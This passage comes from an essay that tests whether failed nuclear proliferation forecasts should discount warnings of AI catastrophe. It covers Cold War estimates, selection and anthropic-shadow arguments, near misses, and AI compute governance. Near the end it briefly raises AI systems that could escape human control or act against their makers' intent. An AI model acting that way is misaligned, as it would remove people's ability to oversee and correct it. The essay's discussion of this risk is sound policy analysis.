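It is harder to find a decision that the memorandum changed, because American and British officials were already citing or acting on the risk of proliferation before McNamara wrote it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was using proliferation as an argument by March 1959. *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy* listed preventing the spread of nuclear weapons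 as a second reason for a ban, after better relations with Moscow. On 27 November 1962, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked for permission to approach the Soviet government about a broader agreement (Rusk 1962, *Secretary of State to the President, 'Agreement on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons'*). McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, sent Kennedy's approval the next day (Bundy 1962, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*).

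Burr and Montford attribute the mid-1963 breakthrough to other events. The Cuban missile crisis had made both sides more interested in a treaty, the three leaders were writing to one another secretly, and Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June pleased the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. McNamara's warning may have helped sustain an effort that was already under way.

The treaty also does poorly on the live-option test. It still allowed underground testing because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, while the United States asked for eight to ten, although Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five. Even a broader ban might have achieved little. In February 1963 analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that a test ban would do much to hinder proliferation, though they thought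 it would improve the chances of other measures.

The treaty was least likely to stop the states that most wanted the bomb, and American intelligence expected this. In July 1963 the CIA told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the treaty would deter states politically and psychologically, except for China, France and Israel. It also expected India to sign but to face strong domestic pressure to build the bomb once China had tested one, particularly after Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was gone. The forecast was good. France and China refused to sign, Israel built a weapon without an open test, and India tested underground in 1974. McNamara's argument about cost was also open to doubt, since the government's Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee concluded in April 1964 that the expense of underground testing was unlikely to deter a government that wanted the bomb.

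McNamara called a ban a "necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for keeping the number of nuclear states small. Lavoy takes him to mean a partial ban, which governments did adopt, so on that reading his claim is consistent with what happened. Burr and Montford take him to mean a comprehensive ban, which seems likelier because the administration was still seeking a comprehensive treaty in February 1963. If they are right, his claim fails, because the number stayed small even though no comprehensive ban has ever come into force. A defender of McNamara could not then reply that governments took the step he considered essential.

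### The Gilpatric committee and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

According to the Council for a Livable World, Johnson announced the Gilpatric committee on 1 November 1964, about two weeks after China's first nuclear test. The committee reported on 21 January 1965.

The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation said that unless the United States soon took "energetic and comprehensive steps", more countries would start weapons programs at an accelerating rate, possibly within months. It said that if India or Japan decided to build the bomb, countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably do the same, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany and other European countries to abstain.

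The committee wanted the widest possible treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with strong pressure on important countries to join, and it did not want the treaty to wait for a decision on a proposed nuclear force shared among NATO members. It suggested offering India protection against nuclear attack and scientific projects that might bring the same prestige as a bomb. The United States, it said, should tell Israel that American assurances against an Egyptian attack would end if Israel acquired nuclear weapons. The committee also wanted officials to prepare economic restrictions severe enough to reverse a country's decision to build the bomb, and suppliers to agree to sell nuclear materials only under inspection.

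Johnson received the warning directly from the committee, which presented its report to him with Rusk, McNamara and the vice president in the room, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. His response is less clear. Bundy had told him beforehand that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that there would be no public discussion of the report for the time being. Bundy also circulated a draft presidential order to carry out the recommendations, but the White House never formally issued it.

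Diplomacy did speed up. In Asterisk, Robichaud dates serious negotiations on the NPT to 1965. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American dealings with Moscow, treats the two governments' 1964–66 agreement on NATO nuclear sharing and the NPT as a single case. The shared NATO force had been a serious obstacle because the Soviet Union feared it would bring West Germany closer to its own bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968.

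But the idea of a treaty was older than the committee. Ireland introduced the first of several United Nations resolutions against proliferation in 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Position Paper*, which officials wrote in 1964 while waiting for China's test, was already about non-proliferation. A draft program in the National Security Archive's collection called for a treaty with the Soviet Union and a position on the NATO force that would make the treaty easier to reach.

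Historians disagree about how much the report contributed. The National Security Archive calls it a milestone in American policy, but also notes that George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT, does not mention it in his account of the treaty's origins. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates it as the most important American arms control report to have received so little notice. Rusk discussed it with the West German ambassador in July 1965, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965), so it had not been forgotten. A secret report can change the minds of a few senior officials without leaving much trace, so Bunn's omission is weak evidence against its influence. A stronger reason for doubt is that China's test could have prompted both the report and the diplomacy.

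The live-option test gives a mixed result. India, Israel and Pakistan had the strongest reasons to want a bomb, and they stayed out of the NPT. West Germany objected strongly to the draft treaty, which may suggest that it had something to lose, but the US embassy in Bonn reported in April 1966 that the country would "almost certainly not" start a weapons program unless its security position changed radically. Lavoy reports that President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons and that both refused. Egypt abandoned the effort after its defeat by Israel in 1967 and signed the NPT the next year, hoping that Israel would follow. The refusals closed one route to a bomb, but I know of no evidence that American forecasts influenced them.

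Much of what the committee called for never happened, so we can also check its conditional forecast. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a comprehensive test ban, a halt to producing bomb material or a 30 percent cut in missiles and bombers, and suppliers did not agree on common rules until the mid-1970s. Yet the predicted chain reaction didn't start within months. India took nine more years to test a device, and Japan never built one. The NPT may have been the step that mattered, but it opened for signature three and a half years after the report called the danger imminent. The committee had said only that the acceleration might begin within months, so this evidence doesn't cleanly refute the forecast, but it does suggest that the committee greatly overstated the urgency.

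Lavoy gives policymakers more credit. He writes that non-proliferation became a top priority under Johnson and that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed considerably as a result. But he also describes a 1985 memorandum by the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint intelligence estimates, that attributed the improved outlook mainly to developing countries having weaker incentives to build the bomb than analysts once thought. The memorandum added that changes over the previous decade had mostly increased the disadvantages of a weapon and reduced its expected benefits. The council thus gave more weight to errors in the earlier forecasts than to policy, and the changes it described came mainly after 1975, too late to explain why Kennedy's figures were wrong.

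### The response to India's test

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 produced faster action than any forecast had. The main suppliers agreed on their list of restricted items, known as the "trigger list", and began meeting in London to work out further rules. Robichaud reports that NPT membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. The Gilpatric committee had proposed an agreement among suppliers in 1965, with little result, so governments seem to have needed a demonstration before they acted.

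India's test prompted both gloomier forecasts and new controls, so their appearance at about the same time does not show that the forecasts caused the controls. In his survey for Brookings, Yusuf finds no steady connection between forecasts and policy over the decades. Intelligence estimates influenced American policy in some periods and were at odds with it in others.

The CIA's study of December 1975 came too late to explain the trigger list or the London meetings. It is also hard to defend the forecast by arguing that policy worked, because the CIA said that nuclear materials and technology were "already too widely available" for safeguards and regulation to be effective. If controls and pressure did stop several of the ten countries on its list, the CIA misjudged the controls, and otherwise it misjudged the countries.

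South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence that American pressure stopped countries that might otherwise have built nuclear weapons. Both had secret weapons programs and were trying to obtain the means to extract plutonium. American officials warned South Korea that buying a French extraction plant would endanger its alliance with the United States and American financing for its power reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan promised later that year not to extract plutonium, but secretly resumed work. In 1988, after the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute defected, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

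In these cases, officials received a warning, acted on it and gave the danger of a bomb as their reason. The programs stopped, though Taiwan's had to be stopped twice. But the warnings that mattered were intelligence about what two particular governments were buying. Their success does little to defend forecasts that ten or twenty countries would soon have the bomb, which are a very different kind of warning. Economic strategy, which Solingen stresses, may also have made both governments unusually willing to give in.

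Two of the ten countries on the CIA's list built the bomb, so the list was five times as long as it should have been. Giving full credit for both cases would add two more countries that were on course to build it, and the list would still be 2.5 times as long as it should have been.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa, one of the two countries that did build the bomb. It asked the United States to help attack one of South Africa's main nuclear plants, according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but the United States did not take up the idea. Diplomatic pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test but did not stop it from later building six nuclear weapons.

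### States that abstained for their own reasons

Canada had nearly everything it needed to build a bomb but almost no wish to build one. McNamara's table put it one or two years from a first test, closer than Sweden or Israel, and listed its motivation as "very low". A Canadian minister had told parliament in December 1945 that the country had no intention of making atomic bombs, and the American estimate of 1961 placed Canada among the unlikely candidates. No later warning can be credited with preventing a Canadian bomb, and any forecast that expected one was wrong.

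Sweden is a harder case because it had a real option to build a bomb. Its military carried out covert weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, and the 1961 estimate listed Sweden among the likely candidates. The 1958 estimate had said that Sweden would probably build a bomb if disarmament made no progress, but the US embassy in Stockholm objected in its covering memorandum that this was stated too flatly.

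The test ban was some progress, but less than the Swedes had wanted. According to the State Department's *Sweden Still Faces Question of Nuclear Weapons* (1963), they had hoped the treaty would ban all tests and lead to restrictions on making and using nuclear weapons. They welcomed the treaty, but it did not settle whether Sweden should arm itself. By December 1964 the CIA nevertheless thought it more likely than not that Sweden would not start a weapons program that decade, and Sweden did not start one.

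The Gilpatric committee had named Sweden as one of the countries to press, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. The treaty probably made binding a decision that Swedish politics had already largely settled. Foreign diplomacy may have done slightly more, since the prospect of an agreement gave Swedish opponents of the bomb an argument for waiting. I would give the warnings at most a small share of the credit.

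### Warnings that did harm

Acting on a warning can also do harm, even when the warning is correct. American officials correctly expected China to build a bomb, and Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. Fuhrmann lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among the options. In April 1964 a State Department planning paper concluded that a Chinese bomb was not important enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. That September, Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than make an unprovoked attack. China did test, and the United States avoided a war that might have been worse than a Chinese bomb.

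Israel decided differently about Iraq. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and Israel would have been lost. The case meets the tests of receipt, action and reasoning about as clearly as any could.

It is disputed whether the reactor gave Iraq a realistic path to a bomb, and Fuhrmann notes that the effectiveness of the raid is still debated. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to international inspection, which should have made it hard to use for weapons, but many people regarded it as the center of Iraq's nuclear program. Hymans blames the raid for Iraq's secret bomb project. He argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that it so offended Iraqi scientists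 that they responded enthusiastically when Saddam ordered them to build a weapon. If he is right, Begin's warning was closer to what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but Hymans attributes that to mismanagement, and nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor.

The project that followed helped cause a second error, American officials' later belief that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons program. They had missed the project, and when the 1991 Gulf War exposed it, many observers concluded, wrongly in Hymans's view, that Iraq had been only months from a bomb. He argues that fear of being too late the next time was a key driver of George W. Bush's decision to invade in 2003. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991.

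If nobody had been able to search Iraq, supporters of the war could have presented the absence of an Iraqi bomb after 2003 as proof that acting on the warning had worked. Leaders had received the warning, acted on it and cited it constantly. Only evidence from inside Iraq revealed that there had been nothing to prevent. The United States had begun a long and deadly war because of a danger that didn't exist, and any account of the good that warnings have done has to include this kind of harm too.

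### The sceptic's objection

A sceptic can fairly complain that "the warning worked" will excuse any failed forecast. A forecaster who may always say this can never be shown wrong, whether or not the predicted event happens, so a record of such forecasts would contain no information.

The four tests answer part of the complaint, because they depend on evidence other than the outcome and because warnings can fail them.

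| Warning | Received | New action followed | Reasoning cited | Live option closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara's memorandum, 1963 | Yes | Doubtful; test ban talks began in 1958 | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Gilpatric report, 1965 | Yes | In part; work on a treaty had begun | Disputed | Possibly, in a few states |
| Intelligence on South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Taiwan resumed work |
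| Forecasts of a Swedish bomb | Yes | Pressure to join a treaty | In part | Mostly by Swedish politics |
| Israeli warnings about Osiraq, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed; the raid may have spurred a program |
| American warnings about Iraq, 2002–03 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; there was no program |

This answer is weaker than it seems, because the tests of action and reasoning are fairly easy to pass. Large governments act constantly, so some measure will follow almost any warning. Officials also cite dangers to justify policies they want for other reasons. A halt in nuclear testing appealed to the Eisenhower administration largely because it would improve America's image abroad, and public fear of radioactive fallout created much of the pressure for a treaty. Someone who read only the speeches about proliferation would give the forecasts too much credit.

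The sceptic might add that a defender can choose afterwards which response to pair with which warning. Kennedy's defenders can credit his forecast with the test ban, the NPT or the export controls of the 1970s, whichever looks most effective. The best protection is for forecasters to say in advance what would avert the danger and by when. McNamara and the Gilpatric committee came close to doing so, which is why we can find fault with them. Kennedy referred only to successful negotiations, so his defenders have many more responses to choose from.

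The live-option test is the most informative, but it often gives no firm answer. McNamara's list shows how much its answer can change a forecast's measured error. Only two of the eight states on the list had armed by 1973, so as a prediction it was four times too long. Three of the others, West Germany, Japan and Australia, were American allies. If all three would have armed without American policy, the list was only 1.6 times too long. That surely gives policy too much credit, because McNamara himself saw little motivation in Japan or Australia, and because the alliances already existed when he wrote. If policy stopped only West Germany, the list was about 2.7 times too long.

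## How selection and survival distort the record

Each ratio between McNamara's list and the outcome measures the error of one forecast. A critic needs to know that the forecasts people cite are a fair sample of those experts made before turning such errors into a general discount. The distortion from an unfair sample is called a selection effect. In the nuclear record, critics' memories and their usual choice of cases make past warnings look worse than they were. Because only survivors can look back, the danger might also look smaller than it was, though philosophers dispute whether survival has this effect.

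### What people remember

Of the 12 main forecasts from 1948 to 1975, only four were far too high, and two, about the Soviet Union and Israel, underestimated proliferation. A reader who knows only Kennedy's figures will conclude that experts overstate the number of new nuclear states by a factor of three to five.

Among the forecasts that can be compared with what happened, the ratio of predicted to actual new nuclear states ranges from one half, for the October 1964 estimate (which predicted one new state when there were two), to nine, for Beaton's second book. Someone who knew only Kennedy's forecast would divide the number in the next warning by at least three, but the full list makes it much less clear what to divide by.

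Kennedy's forecast became the famous one because a president gave large round numbers at a press conference, while the CIA's more accurate estimate that June stayed secret for decades. People also have little reason to quote a correct forecast that nothing dramatic would happen. Even the 12 forecasts are not a random sample, because governments choose which documents to release and historians choose which to discuss.

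Experts also remember selectively, but in a way that pushes their forecasts upward. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American specialists read nuclear history as a steady growth in the number of nuclear states. They remember the states that surprised them by getting the bomb but forget those that surprised them by giving it up. He blames much of this on the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. The term came from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by themselves and may become a cancer. The metaphor suggests that any state able to build a bomb will do so, and that each new bomb will lead to others.

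Pelopidas gives examples of experts resisting good news. South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, but American intelligence remained suspicious long after international inspections ended. When searchers found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion. Egypt also fits the idea of a chain reaction badly, because it gave up its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s, after a military defeat by Israel and when more was known about Israel's own program.

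By his count, ten states had nuclear weapons on their territory in 1991 and six did five years later. He leaves out India, which had tested a device but not declared an arsenal. Three of the four states that dropped out were Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet weapons and which he hesitates to call proliferators. Without them, the count falls only from seven to six, but a history that records only new arrivals would leave out any such decline.

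If Pelopidas is right, he has found a source of error that inflates forecasts, which is what the sceptic needs. But he says that nearly all American experts and policymakers shared this view of history, and the June 1963 estimate doesn't fit that claim, because it predicted that most of the capable countries would stop short of a bomb. He also takes Yusuf's finding that forecasters were too pessimistic as evidence that welcome surprises far outnumbered unwelcome ones, but the secret estimates only partly support Yusuf's finding. Experts may well have predicted too much proliferation because they forgot the states that abstained, but critics will overstate that error if they remember only the worst forecasts.

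### Which cases go into the count

Ten states, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons. A critic also has to decide which states to compare them with, because the base rate depends on that choice.

| Reference class | States or projects | Built the bomb | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the United Nations in 2011 | 192 | 10 | 5% |
| Countries named in the forecasts of 1957–75 | 36 | 6 | 17% |
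| States that ever engaged in military nuclear activity, on Pelopidas's broadest count | 39 | 10 | 26% |
| Projects with a clear commitment from top leaders, on Hymans's count | 17 | 10 | 59% |

All of these figures describe the same history. As with Tetlock's list of candidates, adding implausible states lowers the base rate. The low figure suits a question about states in general, and the high one suits a question about a government already committed to building a bomb. Neither is a good starting point for a country like Sweden in 1960, which could build a bomb but had not decided whether to.

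People who list failed predictions of doom have even more freedom to choose their examples, because no complete list of warnings exists. They usually leave out the warnings that came true. In October 2025 an online essayist responded with a list of such warnings. Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and few educated people can now recite an epic poem. Opponents of coffee houses feared for the social order, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses. Textile workers expected machines to take their jobs, and machines did. The essayist thinks most such changes were worthwhile but does not think the people who warned about them were wrong.

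A reader objected that these examples were hand-picked too, and offered some failed warnings: a prediction that the Rapture would come the month before, claims that the Y2K bug would cause mass death, and fears that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism. The objection is sound, because sceptics claim only that people tend to overestimate harm, and a list of successful warnings has the same weakness that Scott Alexander found in lists of false alarms.

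The essayist also scores predictions generously. The prediction that coffee houses would destroy society counts as correct only if we reduce it to a prediction that they would help some rebels. By that standard Kennedy was right too, since nuclear weapons did spread. Most of the examples also concern customs, skills and jobs, and correctly foreseeing that machines would replace weavers does not show that anyone can foresee the end of civilization.

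Some warnings could be classed either as false alarms or as warnings that helped prevent a disaster. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, which may be why there were few problems when the date changed. Sceptics reply that countries which did little also had few problems. But many of those countries had fewer computers, or used software that Western companies had already fixed.

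The best protection against hand-picking is to set a rule for which warnings to count before looking at the results. Miller's review of early intelligence assessments comes close, because he chose them by subject and period rather than by fame. But even a perfect rule would miss any correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it came true.

### Who is left to count

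Observer selection arises because only survivors can examine the record. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of ancestry. Every living person's ancestors, back to the earliest life, lived long enough to reproduce. Most lines of descent died out, but anyone who judged early life only by their own ancestors would think it remarkably safe.

Survivorship bias hardly affects the count of nuclear states. If the number had reached 25, as Kennedy feared, people would probably have survived to count them. But having more nuclear states might also have raised the chance of a war that left no one to count them.

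Observer selection has little effect here, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in 1963 a world with few nuclear states and a world with 25 were equally likely, and that the first carried no risk of extinction and the second a 10 percent risk. Among worlds with survivors, the share with 25 nuclear states would be 0.45/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 47 percent, down from 50 percent. Observer selection therefore cannot explain why forecasts of the number of nuclear states were several times too high.

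Survivorship bias hardly affects the absence of limited nuclear wars. If a war had destroyed ten cities in 1970, billions of people would have survived and known about it. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore mostly ordinary evidence. The bias matters for wars that would have left few or no people to look back. Even there, a long history of very high risk would probably have included some smaller nuclear wars that survivors would know about.

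### Learning from survival

Suppose two hypotheses about a past period start out equally likely. Humanity had a 50 percent chance of extinction under the dangerous hypothesis and no chance under the safe one. Given that humanity survived, how likely is the dangerous hypothesis now?

Ordinary updating uses Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The dangerous and safe hypotheses each start at 0.5. Survival had a probability of 0.5 under the dangerous hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so the products are 0.25 and 0.5. The dangerous hypothesis now has a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third. If a second such period lies ahead, the estimated chance of extinction in it is one third of 50 percent, or about 17 percent, compared with 25 percent before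 the first period.

Someone might object to this update because nobody could have observed extinction, so people were bound to find that they had survived, whichever hypothesis was true. On that view, survival isn't evidence for either hypothesis, so the probability of the dangerous one stays at 50 percent and the chance of extinction in the next period stays at 25 percent. The disagreement matters for AI because a sceptic may cite humanity's survival of earlier technologies as evidence against the risk, and a believer in the risk may reply that any survivors could make the same argument.

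### The anthropic shadow

The best-known argument of this kind is in a paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), *Anthropic Shadow*. The name refers to the catastrophes that people cannot find in their past because the catastrophes would have prevented those people from existing. The paper's simplest model has two quantities. *P* is the probability that a catastrophe, such as a gigantic volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and *Q* is the probability that humanity survives it. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

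*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or one in 11, whereas the true probability of an eruption was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who estimate the danger from their own past will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Because this factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, they also say we should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

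Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, argued that survival alone cannot show that cosmic disasters are rare. To avoid this survivorship bias, they used the Earth's formation date as evidence. If disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

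Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, that have left a geological record spanning millions of years. They list nuclear war and AI among the threats to humanity's existence, but say that the distant past generally offers little statistical information about dangers that people create. Applying their factor of 5.5 to the Cold War would go well beyond what they showed.

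### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. The formula gives the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. But people who study the past know the number of eruptions and want to find the rate. For them, Thomas argues, two effects cancel out. The first is that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare. The second is that, given that they survived, a small number of past eruptions suggests a rate higher than the one they observe. The anthropic shadow argument includes only the second effect.

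Suppose that survivors look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a rate of one in 11, and that each eruption had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. If the true rate was one in two, the chance of surviving all 22 periods was about two in a million. If it was one in 11, the chance was about 15 percent. Survival alone therefore favors the lower rate by nearly 80,000 to one. Among survivors, finding only two eruptions is about 15 times more likely if the true rate was one in two, but the two facts together still favor the lower rate by about 5,000 to one.

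The survivors would get the same result by treating eruptions like tosses of a biased coin and ignoring that some might have been fatal. Once they know how many eruptions occurred, the absence of fatal ones reflects how deadly eruptions are, not how often they happen.

Thomas compares the anthropic shadow with a more familiar error. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. But if the researcher picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Both groups consist entirely of survivors, so the difference in evidence comes from how the researcher chose them.

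Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars to show which case humanity resembles. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat the Earth's long survival as ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about the Earth's history, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact bears on volcanoes. If Jill should conclude that the rate is low, so should Jack, even though he could never have observed an Earth that hadn't survived.

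The same reasoning undercuts Tegmark and Bostrom's more elaborate method. At the same level of confidence, they concluded that sterilizing disasters happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that survival alone supports a limit of once every 4.5 billion years, so Tegmark and Bostrom's correction made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

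Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached a similar conclusion with an example about guns. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. A player who plans to keep the same gun for the next turn has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both turns, compared with about one in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch. Yet someone who thinks the player learns nothing from surviving should not mind switching. Jonas Moss defended the anthropic shadow in the essay's comments and later withdrew the defense.

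### Where the assumptions matter

The reply to the anthropic shadow depends partly on how people should reason about their own place in the world, which remains controversial. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also consider worlds with more observers more likely in advance. In a comment on Rose's 2024 forum post about Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell applied both assumptions to the two hypotheses above, with one planet and one observer in each period. Before the danger has passed, the dangerous hypothesis has a probability of 60 percent under self-sampling and 50 percent under self-indication. After survival, its probability is one third under both.

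The assumptions agree less closely in larger worlds. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that if there are two inhabited planets, they give somewhat different answers even after survival. In the example above, self-sampling would then give about 37 percent instead of 33, which is still a clear reduction from 50 percent.

A defender of the shadow can keep the figure at 50 percent only by making a special choice about which observers to count. Crisford shows that the defense works if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Nobody has given a good reason for restricting the comparison this way, and it is unclear what "the same point" would mean on another planet. *How to Select Observers* (2020) warns that selection effects can change completely with the assumptions, so anyone who invokes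 or dismisses them should state their assumptions.

The case for ordinary updating is stronger, so a sceptic may count humanity's survival as evidence, but it is weak evidence about small risks. The world has had at least two nuclear states for 77 years. If the annual risk of extinction through nuclear war had been 5 percent, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 percent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The chance would have been 46 percent at an annual risk of 1 percent, and 93 percent at 0.1 percent. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, even though the risk is ten times lower.

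### What near misses can add

Near misses offer information that a clean record doesn't, because survivors can study them. The best known happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes how the Soviet Union had sent four submarines to the Atlantic with authority to launch a nuclear attack without further orders from central command. American ships were trying to force one of them, B-59, to the surface.

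According to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, panicked, called for an urgent dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the stairway delayed him. During the delay, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, realized that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and he calmed Savitsky down.

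The witnesses disagree about important details. In Savranskaya's account, the crisis came after the submarine had surfaced. Peace News reports that three other officers all said the order came while it was still under water and that Savitsky then changed his mind. The National Security Archive calls the account by one of them, Vadim Orlov, controversial. But according to the Archive, Arkhipov implicitly confirmed in a 1997 conference talk that the captain could have used the torpedo that night. It is less clear that he would have, since two other officers had to agree before he could fire, and Arkhipov evidently did not.

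The other famous case is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. But Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and decide to retaliate before other sensors showed that nothing was coming.

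Whether these incidents nearly led to war is disputed. A 2014 report by Chatham House, a British research institute, concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying the rules. The report found at least 13 cases of near use since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, also thinks that experts have exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons. It is consistent to believe that few states wanted the bomb and that those that had it came close to using it.

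Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and war was not close. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. Both sides can cite the same events, such as Petrov's decision, which can be read as evidence that peace depended on one man's judgment or that the system included people to exercise judgment.

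The known near misses are also a selected sample. Governments have reason to hide their mistakes, and Aghlani, in *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks secrecy probably still conceals other incidents. The political scientist Andrew Bennett agrees that the list is biased and incomplete, but suggests that a fuller one could help establish a minimum for the risk. That works only if the listed incidents were dangerous. Writers who collect near misses prefer dramatic stories, so a list can omit serious incidents and include trivial ones.

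The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely each nuclear incident was to lead to war. Thomas's example avoids this by assuming that Jack knows how likely each eruption was to kill everyone, so he only has to count eruptions. If each of the 13 incidents had an independent 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war was about 12 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was about 75 percent. The absence of war favors the 1 percent figure, but only by about 3.5 to one. Historians may yet learn exactly what Savitsky ordered, but that would not establish how often a captain in his position would have fired.

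## Whether the restraints on nuclear weapons exist for AI

Premise 4 of the argument from failed forecasts is that whatever made the nuclear forecasts too high is also inflating forecasts of AI catastrophe. The clearest error in the pessimistic nuclear forecasts was counting the states that could build a bomb without considering what would hold most of them back. Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI only if AI has comparable restraints and they have overlooked them. A forecaster who has already allowed for export controls and cautious companies has no reason to lower their estimate again.

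The comparison can also weaken the sceptic's case, because the nuclear outcome is less reassuring about AI if AI lacks a restraint that kept the number of nuclear states low.

### Robichaud's case for hope

In Asterisk, Robichaud draws three lessons for managing the risks of AI. First, weak early rules can grow stronger, as the NPT did when it became a serious system of controls after about three decades and several shocks. Second, regulators need to know which capabilities are harmful and which inputs they depend on. Robichaud thinks the limiting factor for AI is most likely computing power, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train when he wrote, and governments can locate and observe the servers. Third, norms matter. Leaders chose not to pursue nuclear weapons that were within their reach, and he hopes for similar norms against deploying AI that has a clear path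 to misuse or could escape human control.

He concedes that the analogy can break down quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency can do its job because governments understand what a safe reactor is, what an accident is and which activities bring a state closer to a bomb. They have no such consensus about which AI activities are unsafe, or even whether anyone should monitor them. Someone who finds a server cluster can't easily tell whether its owner is using it to do harm. Separating military from peaceful uses is central to nuclear inspection. With AI, that distinction would miss much of the danger, because AI safety researchers worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that don't do what their makers intend.

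Robichaud also admits that the nuclear taboo followed the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He compares AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when researchers could see that harm was possible but not what form it would take. He thinks blocking all further AI development would be undesirable even if it were possible, because AI could bring enormous benefits.

His main claim, that a powerful technology does not inevitably spread, needs only one example, and nuclear weapons provide it. But his lesson about rules growing stronger depends on having warning signs and time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a comparison of ways to regulate AI chips, gives reason to doubt there will be enough time. It notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is advancing fast enough to require institutions sooner.

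### A scarce input

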